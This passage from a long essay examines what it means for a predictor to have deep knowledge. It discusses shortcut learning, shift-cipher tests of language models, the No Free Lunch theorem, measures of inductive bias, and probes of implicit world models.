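A similar argument applies to accuracy. Suppose that some program, however slow, computes the right answers. A short program can then search for the first input of length n that a given predictor gets wrong, and if there is one, it has at least a fixed share of the probability. A predictor whose error rate under m falls to zero as inputs get longer must therefore be right about every input beyond some length. Bogdanov and Trevisan, in *Average-Case Complexity*, present a similar result, that solving a problem well on average under the universal distribution is as hard as solving it in the worst case. So if "natural" means "simple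 to describe", the natural standard is nearly as demanding as the worst-case standard it was meant to avoid. The pigeon formulas illustrate the problem, since they take one sentence to describe.

The theorem's guarantee is weaker for inputs of ordinary size, because c can be huge. It is roughly 2 to the power of the number of bits in the search program. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the share of xₙ might be as small as 1 in 10³⁰¹. For a method that needs 2ⁿ steps in the worst case, the theorem then guarantees an average of only 2^(n−1000) steps, which is less than one step until n reaches 1,000.

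There is also a way to amend the definition. The search in step 2 takes far longer than any process that produces problems in practice, so theorists often consider only distributions that a fast program can sample from. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes a theorem by Antunes and Fortnow about these. Given a technical assumption about randomness, a problem is easy on average for all such distributions if and only if some algorithm solves every input x within time

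2^O(Kᵖᵒˡʸ(x) − K(x) + log |x|),

where |x| is the length of x and Kᵖᵒˡʸ(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x quickly. The difference between the two program lengths is small for a random list, which has no short program of either kind. It is also small for a sorted list, whose short program is fast. It is large only for inputs like xₙ, whose short descriptions take very long to unpack, and the algorithm may be slow on those.

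"Simple to describe and quick to produce" is thus a better candidate for what "natural" means, but some natural instances are easy to produce and apparently hard to solve. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. People rely on this difficulty to keep messages secret. It is also unclear how much harder the worst case can be than the average case for distributions that are easy to sample from. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has shown that if all problems in a broad class that includes satisfiability were easy on average, they would also be easy in the worst case. The best result so far, by Hirahara, is that they could then be solved in time 2^O(n/log n) in the worst case, only a little better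 than exponential.

### Shortcuts also work on natural instances

A more serious problem with the natural standard is that a shortcut can meet it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. Zech and colleagues measured success by the probability that a network gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it, so a coin toss would achieve 0.5. The network trained on both collections achieved 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

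On the two collections, a predictor would have scored 0.861 just by ranking every Mount Sinai image above all the others. Networks could take this shortcut, because they could identify the institution from the image more than 99.9% of the time. The test used natural instances, since the X-rays were real and the patients were the ones who happened to come in. Knowing the hospital even gives a doctor there some information about how likely pneumonia is. But the hospital's identity has nothing to do with what is in a patient's lungs, and the information became useless in Indiana.

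Robert Geirhos and colleagues collected many such cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) and constructed a simple one. Their training images showed stars only at the lower left or upper right, and moons only at the upper left or lower right. A network trained on these images classified new ones by position rather than shape. Both rules fit the training data perfectly and would do equally well on test images made the same way. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommended tests in which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, such as stars at the upper left.

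The same ambiguity can arise when developers train a language model to act on a user's behalf. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) considers a model that learns to shop online from recorded purchases. The model can predict the next click by checking the product against the user's request or by continuing a familiar sequence of clicks, and success on the recordings doesn't show which it is doing. As a remedy, the paper proposes replacing the request with a similar one during training, leaving everything else unchanged, and teaching the model that the recorded response is now less likely.

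### A cipher that is easier when the answer makes sense

Shift ciphers are one way to test this kind of reliance on what usually happens. A shift cipher encodes a message by moving every letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places, starting again at A after Z. Decoding moves every letter back by the same number, whatever the message says. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would still decode likely sentences better than unlikely ones, because they are trained mostly to predict the next word in internet text.

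They took 100 sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less likely set by replacing some words with improbable ones of the same length, and the least likely set by then shuffling the words, producing sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They encoded all three sets by shifting each letter 13 places and checked that the coded versions were about equally improbable as text. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the least likely ones.

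The mistakes fit the prediction. In another test, McCoy and colleagues changed one word of a likely sentence to a similar but implausible one, for example "own" to "owl". Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 gave the plausible word more often than the correct one. Bayes' rule explains how this could happen:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

If a model understood the cipher perfectly, the first factor on the right would be zero for every sentence but one, and the second factor wouldn't matter. But suppose the model's imperfect reading of the letters favours "owl" by 20 to 1, while ordinary English favours "own" by 1,000 to 1. The product of the two factors then favours "own" by 50 to 1.

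This bias is useful on natural instances. People who post coded messages nearly always write sentences that make sense, and people reading smudged handwriting also use context to choose between similar words. Changing the shift gives stronger evidence that GPT-4 lacked a general grasp of the cipher. It decoded 82% of the likely sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. A person who can count back one letter or three can also count back two. Shifts of one, three and 13 are the most common on the internet, and GPT-4 scored below 3% on all the others. With a shift of ten, it once answered with the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. McCoy and colleagues asked the models to answer without working through the steps. They claimed only that some cases are harder than others for these models, not that the hard ones are impossible.

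OpenAI's o1, which generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers, did much better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, gave an early version of it the same sentences. It decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. The gap of 45 percentage points was no smaller than GPT-4's 38, although o1 was far more accurate on both sets. It also tended to generate more reasoning for the unlikely sentences. It had less trouble than GPT-4 with rare tasks. On likely sentences, it did about as well with a shift of 12 as with the much more common shift of 13, and its accuracy on the two shifts differed only when the sentences were less likely.

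*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) explains why shift ciphers are well suited to testing whether rare shifts are simply more difficult. A larger shift requires more intermediate steps, but the common shifts are scattered among the rare ones, so experimenters can separate a shift's difficulty from its frequency. A model that worked only by counting would do better with a shift of two than with a shift of three.

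Other tests of early reasoning models gave mixed results. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) showed 18 models three examples of a cipher and asked them to decode a fourth message. The nine ciphers ranged from reversing the text to schemes with a keyword. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decoded 45% of the messages exactly, ahead of o1 with 41%, and no model got more than 8% with the keyword cipher. *CipherBank* messages often contain passport numbers and similar details, which a model cannot guess from context. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a trial in which another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, decoded a message but failed to encode one. Its intermediate steps were correct, but it wrote out the final answer incorrectly.

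These scores are now out of date. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested five newer models on finding attacks on encryption schemes designed by professionals. The models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes that had known practical attacks, and they also found an apparently new attack on one scheme. A model that can do this can surely shift letters by two places. But the benchmark groups schemes by how well they have resisted attack, not by how likely the hidden messages are, so its results don't show whether models still do better when the answer is likely.

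Such preferences persist, at least in small models. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Nothing in a random string favours any of the 26 possible answers, yet every model clearly preferred some of them, and the preferences differed between models. The wording of a request may also matter. *Adam's Law* (2026) reports that models do better on a task when the request uses more common phrasing, although it presents its explanation only as a hypothesis.

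### Who decides what is natural?

A defender of GPT-4 might dismiss the shuffled sentences because nobody sends messages like that. She might then dismiss the sentence about the owl and shifts of two as well. If she can exclude every input that GPT-4 gets wrong, GPT-4 is perfect on natural instances, but any other predictor would be perfect too if its errors were excluded in the same way. Critics can therefore charge that "natural" only means "whatever the system is good at".

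To answer this objection, the defender must fix the distribution before the test. She could specify all the coded messages that appear on a particular puzzle forum next year, and let somebody else draw a sample. If half of those messages used a shift of two, the GPT-4 of 2023 would fail, and she couldn't exclude them afterwards. The claim that a predictor does well on natural instances could then turn out to be false.

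A system can still influence its own test even when the distribution is fixed in advance. Engineers have learned to write formulas in ways that suit satisfiability solvers, and they may give up on a project if the solver never finishes. A collection of industrial formulas will then contain too many that solvers can handle. A fairer test would include every chip design that a firm needed to check in a given year, including the ones it abandoned.

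People can also choose different distributions and so reach different verdicts. A shopper who always visits the same market might care only about the papayas there, while an importer cares about fruit from every farm on the island. The sticker rule predicts well for the shopper but badly for the importer. The verdict therefore depends on the choice of distribution, much as description length depends on the choice of language, but that doesn't make it circular.

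### When the world changes

A distribution that was accurate last year may be wrong now. How much this matters depends partly on how the world has changed. Suppose that the right answer for each input stays the same, and that only the frequencies of the inputs change. If no input becomes more than k times as common as before, then

new error ≤ k × old error,

because the inputs that the predictor gets wrong can't together become more than k times as common. A decoder that fails only on implausible sentences might be wrong about one message in a thousand. If puzzle setters start writing implausible sentences 50 times as often, its error rises to at most 5%. But this guarantee says nothing about inputs that never occurred before, since no finite k covers a rise from zero. Images from a new hospital can be like this, and a low error at the old hospitals then guarantees nothing.

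If the right answers change, even a predictor that has learned the old structure can fail. Suppose a new disease makes the softest papayas taste bitter. A rule based on softness captured the real structure when the newcomer learned it, but it now gives wrong answers, and only a learner that gets new examples can correct it.

Requiring a predictor to do well however the frequencies shift is too strict. Any input it gets wrong could turn up all the time in the future, so the requirement amounts to the worst-case standard again. A hospital that wants a classifier to keep working when conditions change has to say before the test which other hospitals, machines and groups of patients the classifier should work for.

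## Good performance through inductive bias: the definition and the argument for it

A distribution that somebody fixes in advance settles where a predictor has to do well, but not how it has to manage it. A table that happened to contain every message on the puzzle forum would pass the test. The inductive-bias account therefore adds a requirement about where the success comes from. On this account, a system has deep knowledge of a domain if:

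1. it does well on natural instances of the domain after seeing only a few examples, and
2. it does so because its inductive bias favours the functions that hold there.

This wording is a reconstruction that joins two claims that are easier to find separately. Yudkowsky's *Inductive Bias* compares biases to beliefs, in that a correct one helps a learner learn faster and an incorrect one can leave it worse off than having none. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks' biases suit this structure well. Other definitions of machine understanding have a different emphasis. For example, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) requires an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable prediction, which is closer to the mechanism account.

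Shift ciphers illustrate both clauses. Suppose somebody learns that A has become D in a coded message. If she expects a shift cipher, she can decode the other 25 letters. Somebody who thinks every rearrangement of the alphabet is equally likely has learned about only one letter, and has a 1 in 25 chance of guessing any other letter correctly. The first person does well after a single example because she expects shifts, and the messages in this domain do use shifts.

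### A formal version

Decoding one message doesn't show that a learner understands shift ciphers in general. A learner that ignores its examples and always assumes a shift of three would still decode every message with that shift. A domain therefore has to contain many tasks, such as messages with different shifts. *Learning Model Bias* (Baxter, 2019) calls such a collection of related tasks an environment.

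Let Q be a distribution over the tasks in a domain. Each task t has its own right answers and its own distribution of inputs. The expected error of a learner A after n examples is

Rₙ(A) = E[errₜ(A(S))],

where errₜ is the true error on task t, and the average E runs over tasks t drawn from Q and over sets S of n examples from each task. The first clause requires Rₙ(A) to be low when n is small.

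A low error isn't impressive if the domain is easy. If nearly all papayas are tasty, a learner that always answers "tasty" will rarely be wrong. The definition therefore compares A with a reference learner B, and A's advantage is Rₙ(B) − Rₙ(A). In the cipher example, suppose the test covers only the 25 letters not yet decoded. After one letter, the person who expects shifts has an error of 0, while the person who expects nothing in particular has an error of 24/25.

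To test the second clause, one can change A's bias while keeping its examples and computing power the same. If A's advantage over B disappears, the bias was responsible. The result still depends on the choice of B, since a learner with no preferences is very easy to beat.

### Why every learner needs a bias

The main argument for the account starts from the No Free Lunch theorem. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) considers only errors on inputs outside the training data. Loosely stated, he proves that for any two learners A and B, A has the lower expected error on as many possible truths as B does. By this count, even cross-validation, which tests several learners on held-back examples and chooses the one with the best result, is no better than choosing the one with the worst.

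Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. The task is to predict from these features which kinds are tasty. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of tasty kinds.

Each kind can be written as three digits. Suppose a learner has tasted 000, 100, 010 and 001. Four kinds remain untasted, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 truths agree with everything it has tasted. If the learner considers only affine functions, just one possibility remains. An affine function picks out some of the three digits, possibly none, and returns 1 if an odd number of those digits are 1, and 0 otherwise. It may also reverse all its answers. There are eight ways to pick the digits, each with or without reversal, so there are 16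 affine functions. Only one of them agrees with all four tastings, because bowl 000 shows whether the function reverses its answers, and each of the other three bowls then shows whether one of the digits matters.

The table shows how this learner does on two truths. In one, a bowl is tasty if exactly one of its first two digits is 1, which is an affine function. In the other, a bowl is tasty if at least two of its three digits are 1, which is not affine.

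| Bowl | Tasted? | Exactly one of the first two | Learner's answer | At least two of the three | Learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | no | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | no | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the true rule is affine, the learner is right about all four untasted bowls. But if the true rule is "at least two", the learner tastes four bad bowls, concludes that oatmeal is never tasty, and is wrong about all four untasted bowls. Most people would find the "at least two" rule more natural than an affine one.

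Of the 16 truths that agree with any given set of tastings, the learner gets all four untasted bowls right in one, three right in four, two right in six, one right in four and none right in one, for an average of two out of four. The same holds whatever the first four bowls taste like, so the learner averages 50% on untasted bowls over all 256 truths. Any other learner also averages 50%, including one that works out the affine answer and then gives the opposite.

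Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the common conclusion that all learners are therefore equally good. Giving the 256 truths equal weight makes every untasted bowl an even bet, whatever the tasted ones were like, so naturally all learners tie. Wolpert doesn't claim that they tie in practice. He asks people who favour a learner to justify their belief that it suits the real world, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert should first justify his equal weights.

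They accept a weaker statement, which does not require averaging over truths and is enough for the inductive-bias account. For every learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. For example, the affine learner does badly if the truth is "at least two", but a learner that considered only that rule and its reverse would find the truth after one bowl.

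### What a fitting bias is worth

If the bias takes the form of a prior, one can calculate how much it helps. Suppose a learner gives each hypothesis h a prior probability P(h). Its probability for a whole sequence of labels y is the weighted average of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to y. One term in this average is P(h) × P(y | h), and no term is negative, so

P(y) ≥ P(h) × P(y | h).

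Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

−log₂ P(y) ≤ −log₂ P(y | h) + log₂(1/P(h)).

The left side is the learner's log loss, the total number of bits it would need to encode the labels. The first term on the right is the log loss of h. The learner's total excess loss over h is therefore at most log₂(1/P(h)) bits, however long the sequence is. The proof works for any prior, including Solomonoff's.

The bits also limit the number of mistakes when each hypothesis gives definite answers. If the learner always gives the answer with the most weight behind it, every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true hypothesis h is never eliminated, so the learner makes at most log₂(1/P(h)) mistakes.

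A learner that gives equal weight to all 256 possible truths about oatmeal has a loss bound of log₂ 256 = 8 bits. It loses one bit on each of the eight kinds of bowl, because it gives both outcomes a probability of one half every time it sees a new kind. A learner that gives equal weight to only the 16 affine functions has a bound of 4 bits if the truth is affine. It loses one bit on each of 000, 100, 010 and 001, and nothing afterwards. For ciphers, the same calculation gives 4.7 bits for somebody who considers the 26 possible shifts (counting a shift of zero), and about 88 bits for somebody who considers every rearrangement of the alphabet.

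The affine learner has no guarantee if the truth isn't affine. A more cautious learner could put half of its weight on the 16 affine functions and spread the other half over all 256. Its bound would be 4.9 bits for an affine truth and 9 bits for any other. A uniform prior over all 256 functions gives a bound of 8 bits, so the cautious learner's bound is about three bits lower if the truth is affine and one bit higher if it isn't. Any prior involves a trade like this because its probabilities have to add up to 1, so giving more to one hypothesis leaves less for the others.

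### From the theorem to the definition

These results support the two-clause definition through the following argument.

1. Examples alone don't settle the answers to unseen inputs, so a learner that does well on unseen inputs has an inductive bias.
2. A bias that helps with some truths hurts with others.
3. So a learner that does well across a domain's tasks after a few examples has a bias that favours the functions that hold in that domain.
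4. A bias that favours those functions contains information about the domain.
5. If a system predicts well because it contains information about how a domain works, it has deep knowledge of that domain.
6. So a system that does well on natural instances through a fitting bias has deep knowledge.

The first three steps are solid if the examples are few. A person who gives every rearrangement of the alphabet equal weight will also decode everything once she has seen 25 letters, so we can infer very little about her bias from her success. The average over tasks matters too, because a learner could get one task right by luck. Step 4 is plausible because the saving and the information are the same size. Knowing that the truth about oatmeal is affine rules out 240 of the 256 possibilities, which is worth four bits, the same amount the affine learner saves.

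Step 5 is more doubtful. The theorem establishes that a successful learner needs some bias, but it doesn't follow that a fitting bias is a kind of knowledge. The notches on a key contain information about the lock they match, but nobody thinks the key knows anything. The key also fails the definition because it doesn't predict anything, but it shows that a fit with the world isn't enough. Yudkowsky's comparisons support different answers. He writes that inductive biases are like any other kind of belief, which suggests that a correct one is knowledge. In the comments under the same essay, he compares the prior to a camera and the evidence to light, and adds that nearly all of the information comes from the light. If so, the knowledge might be in the beliefs the learner forms from the evidence, and a good bias would only be an aptitude for acquiring it, like that of a bright student who hasn't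 studied chemistry.

A defender can answer that a fitting bias, unlike a general aptitude, is specific to a subject. The bright student would do equally well in chemistry and Latin, but someone who expects elements to combine in fixed proportions has an advantage only in chemistry. It seems fair to call that expectation knowledge of chemistry.

This answer depends on successful biases being domain-specific, which some researchers dispute. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue against the common view that the no free lunch theorem makes domain-specific knowledge necessary. They think a universal bias towards simplicity lets an algorithm succeed in every interesting domain. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) also argues that induction works if one prefers the simplest theory that fits the data and assumes that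 environments have some structure. A learner might then do well in chemistry because the world in general is orderly, even though the learner's bias contains no information about chemistry in particular.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald are sceptical that learning relies on any such general assumption. Following the philosopher Elliott Sober, they point out that every induction may need some assumption without all of them needing the same one. But the inductive-bias account doesn't have to settle this, because the reference learner can have the universal bias. A learner whose only bias is towards short descriptions would need about 30 worked sums of 20-digit numbers before the carrying rule became shorter than a list of the answers. A learner that already expected arithmetic to go column by column would need far fewer. The difference measures what the second learner knows about arithmetic beyond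 the fact that the world is orderly. With this choice of B, step 4 holds for domain-specific biases and fails for general ones, as it should.

Shortcuts are a bigger problem for the account. Suppose that on every island in a region, one farm grows most of the good papayas and marks them with its own sticker. A learner that looks for stickers first will find the right farm on each island after tasting a few fruits, because its bias fits the region. It satisfies both clauses of the definition, yet it has learned nothing about what makes a papaya taste good. A defender of the account could reply that the learner has deep knowledge of papaya markets, which is partly true, because it has learned that quality varies by farm. Or she could add unmarked fruit to the domain. But if the domain contains only marked fruit at markets, the account has to count the sticker learner as a success, which is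 a real weakness.

The deep knowledge may belong to the person who supplied the bias rather than to the predictor. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that represents a bias. Bayes' rule, for example, produces no answer until somebody supplies a prior. On this view, the rule itself is equally useful in every domain, and only its combination with a prior fits one domain better than another. When a statistician chooses a good prior for a medical study, the definition attributes deep knowledge to the program that contains the prior, although the statistician may have a better claim to it.

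### Predictors that don't learn

Only learners have inductive biases, and a neural network with frozen weights seems no more a learner than a calculator is. If so, the definition doesn't apply to trained models, which are the systems people most often argue about.

But many frozen networks are learners as well as predictors. Suppose a user gives a language model five coded words with their translations, and then a sixth coded word. None of the model's numbers change, but its answer depends on the five pairs. We can write this answer as h(S, x), where S is the set of pairs and x is the new word. For any fixed S, h is a predictor, so the network turns sets of examples into predictors, which makes it a learner. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction in the comments on *Inductive Bias*, where he explains that a prior over sequences never changes as evidence comes in, because priors "are what does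 the updating".

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks to find out how closely a network could approximate Solomonoff's ideal method. They generated a very broad range of training sequences using universal Turing machines, which are abstract computers that can run any program. A network trained this way should pick up the pattern in a new sequence from the sequence itself, without further changes to its weights.

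Models can also learn through further training. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and then adapt it to a new task with a small set of examples. The numbers it starts with affect how it extends those examples, so they are part of the bias of the further training. (Experimenters can investigate this bias by adapting a model to several small data sets and comparing the results.)

A trained model's bias can be very different from that of the procedure that trained it. A network with random starting numbers has no special expectations about ciphers, but after training on thousands of ciphers it may need only one letter. Baxter's theory describes how this can happen. He considers tasks that have a common internal representation, such as recognising different characters after the same preprocessing. If a learner works on n of these tasks at once, the number of examples it needs for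 each grows like

a + b/n,

where a is roughly what one task needs once the learner has the representation, and a + b is what it needs when the learner tackles each task separately. If a were 10 and b were 1,000, a single task would take 1,010 examples, but a hundred tasks together would take only 20 each (ignoring constant factors). *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) adds that after enough tasks, the hypotheses the learner has settled on will probably include good solutions to new tasks from the same environment. This makes it more natural to call the resulting bias knowledge, because the learner acquired it from evidence about the domain.

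The definition still does not distinguish between the two calculators. We could treat a calculator as a learner that ignores its examples and has a prior that gives addition a probability of 1, so that its bias fits perfectly. The calculator with stored sums would then have the same prior for numbers up to 100, so the definition would give both calculators deep knowledge of those sums or neither. A defender should probably accept that the definition covers only systems that learn. It can then distinguish between a pupil who works out how to carry by studying thirty worked sums and one who memorises all thirty, but it does not apply to the calculators.

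### Ruling out theories before the evidence

Yudkowsky has also written about "deep" knowledge in people who choose between theories. In his essay *The Weak Inside View* (2008), he worries about reasoning that extends a trend past a change in its causes. His example is Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady exponential rate. If this rate depends on how fast human engineers think, we can't safely assume it will stay the same once much faster machines do the engineering.

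Adam Shimi has collected many of these remarks. As he reads them, deep knowledge is a highly compressed causal explanation of what sort of hypothesis turns out to be right. It is more useful for ruling things out than for making exact predictions. A physicist who knows thermodynamics can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without studying its gears, but she can't predict from thermodynamics alone which engine will sell best.

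Shimi first thought general relativity was Yudkowsky's example of deep knowledge, and later decided the example was whatever had enabled Einstein to find it. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky claims that Einstein noticed what the known laws of physics had in common and inferred what a law of gravity should look like. General relativity is a predictor, while Einstein's expectations about physical laws are an inductive bias. On this reading, Yudkowsky's idea is close to the two-clause definition. The main difference is that he also wants a causal explanation. The learner that looks for stickers satisfies both clauses, but it has no explanation for why some farms grow better fruit, so Yudkowsky would still consider it shallow.

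The Einstein example is disputed. According to Yudkowsky, Einstein used the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit only to check an answer he had reached by other means. Scott Aaronson replied that Einstein had spent over a year on a wrong approach and abandoned it partly because his calculations didn't fit Mercury's orbit. Shimi accepts that Yudkowsky probably exaggerates, but thinks Einstein must still have eliminated most of the possible theories before he could use the data to identify the right one. If there were a million candidate theories and Einstein's principles ruled out all but four, he would have needed only two bits from observation instead of 20. His inductive bias would then have supplied the other 18 bits, even if he couldn't have found the right theory without the Mercury data.

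One success is weak evidence about anybody's bias, though. Other people have had firm expectations about the laws of nature and been wrong, and they are less famous. Richard Ngo similarly argued in a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky that people easily overestimate how strongly the existing data favour an elegant theory, and that predictions made in advance are almost the only reliable protection. The first clause of the definition provides some of this protection because it requires success on new instances and across many tasks, so a single successful theory isn't enough to meet it.

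### Measuring how much bias a task requires

Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, estimate how many bits of bias a task demands. They start with a broad space of hypotheses and a procedure that draws hypotheses from it at random after fitting them to the training data. The required bias is

I(ε) = −log₂ P[test error of h ≤ ε],

where h is a random hypothesis from this procedure and ε is the error that one is willing to accept. If one in 1,024 of these hypotheses is good enough, the task requires 10 bits.

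In the oatmeal example, 16 hypotheses fit the four tasted bowls and only one of them is right about all the others, so perfect performance requires log₂ 16 = 4 bits of inductive bias. Five of the 16 make at most one mistake, so a learner that may make one mistake needs only log₂(16/5), or about 1.7 bits. The required bias also depends on the starting hypothesis space. If the space contains only affine functions and the true function is affine, only the correct hypothesis fits the tasted bowls, so the task requires no further bias.

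For real tasks, good hypotheses are usually too rare to turn up in a random sample. Boopathy and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the distribution of test errors in the sample they can draw, and use it to estimate the probability of much lower errors. They did this for a very broad family of smooth functions (a Gaussian kernel space) and for nine-layer neural networks. Their estimates in bits are as follows.

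| Task | Smooth functions | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 29 | 1.0 |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Recognising an unfamiliar character from one example | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

Using a neural network seems by itself to supply most of the inductive bias needed to recognize handwritten digits. It helps much less with unfamiliar characters. Boopathy and colleagues explain that the right answer there depends on how a new drawing relates to the labelled examples, and plain networks have no built-in bias about that relationship.

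The exact figures are uncertain because they depend on the curve having the right shape far from the data. An estimate of 2,568 bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶⁸, which no sample could check directly. The theorem that bounds the method's error includes a term for how badly the curve fits, and this term must be small for the estimate to be accurate. An earlier paper from the same group, *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023), gave an upper bound of about 10¹⁶ bits on the requirement for handwritten digits, which is consistent with the new estimate but far too high to be informative.

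Boopathy and colleagues also use their formula to measure how much bias a model provides, by setting ε to the model's test error. On photographs of house numbers, the network AlexNet provides 67.5 bits and the later DenseNet provides 507.1. A model provides no bias if random networks from the space already do better.

This calculation uses only the model's error, so it can't establish the second clause of the definition. A network that had memorised the test photographs would have zero error and get a very high score, whatever its bias was. To find out which functions a learner favours, an experimenter has to give it small sets of examples that several functions fit equally well and see which it returns.

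## Testing for inductive bias: planetary orbits and board games

One way to test whether a predictor has grasped a domain's structure is to check whether its outputs fit that structure, regardless of how it learns. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for domains that have a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In a board game, for instance, each arrangement of the pieces is a state, and each move leads from one state to another.

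Checking whether a predictor's next move is legal can be far too easy a test. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns of 1,000 spaces each, where players drop discs until the board is full, a program that ignores the board and names a column at random suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two different positions may also allow the same moves for the next hundred turns before they differ. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and not the other, but that sequence may be long.

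Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. Their compression test checks whether the predictor allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. Their distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the predictor finds the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

They applied both tests to a map of Manhattan's streets with 4,580 intersections. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on routes, each given as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. One network, trained only on shortest routes, found the shortest route between new pairs of start and destination 97% of the time, and nearly every turn it predicted was legal. But when two routes had reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination, it allowed the same continuations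 only about 10% of the time. It also found only 20% of the continuations that should have distinguished different states.

These faults mattered once the network faced detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced one turn in a hundred with a random legal turn, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With one turn in ten, it fell to 8%. For a network trained on random walks through the city, 97% of routes were valid even when detours replaced half of the turns. This second network distinguished states almost perfectly but failed the compression test for half of them. A map reconstructed from its routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from genuine routes after adding random errors at the same rate as the network's. That map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors weren't just random.

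Language models showed a similar mismatch on puzzles about how to seat three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often allowed different continuations after each. Such scores depend partly on a cut-off, because a language model gives nearly every continuation some probability and the experimenter has to decide how much counts as allowing it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes the scores as sensitive to this cut-off and proposes a method that doesn't need one.

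### Why the tests turned to learning

All these tests examine a predictor on a single task. In a thread about his later work, Vafa (2025) explains the limits of this using Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and Newton, who derived them from a force. Testing predicted positions can't show which theory a predictor uses, but Newton's laws also apply to pendulums and cannonballs. Vafa now thinks that behaviour on new tasks better captures what people want from a foundation model, which is a tool for new problems.

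Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test called an inductive bias probe. They start from the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that a successful learner must favour some functions over others. Some functions depend only on the states of a given world model, and others do not. When a foundation model that has learned the world model adapts to a few examples, it should favour the functions that depend only on those states.

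### How the probe works

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) illustrates the simplest case with a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves, and a network trains on long records of these calls. If there are five pads and the frog starts on the first, the calls "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave it on the second pad.

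1. The experimenter postulates a world model. Here the states are the five pads, and the rule φ assigns each sequence of calls x to the pad φ(x) where the frog ends up.
2. She flips a coin for each pad to label it 0 or 1. She then makes a small dataset D by labelling 100 sequences according to the pad on which they end.
3. She fine-tunes the network on D, which means training it further on those examples. The result is a predictor m_D, which she applies to sequences outside D.
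4. She returns to the original network and repeats this with new coin flips, until she has 100 datasets and 100 predictors.
5. She compares the predictors' answers on pairs of sequences.

The probe doesn't measure accuracy, because there may be no single right answer. If no sequence in D ends on the fourth pad, either label for that pad is consistent with the world model, but all sequences that end there must get the same label.

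Two scores measure how well the answers follow the states. The score for respecting state is the probability that two inputs in the same state get the same answer:

P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)].

The score for distinguishing state is the probability that two inputs in different states get different answers:

1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)].

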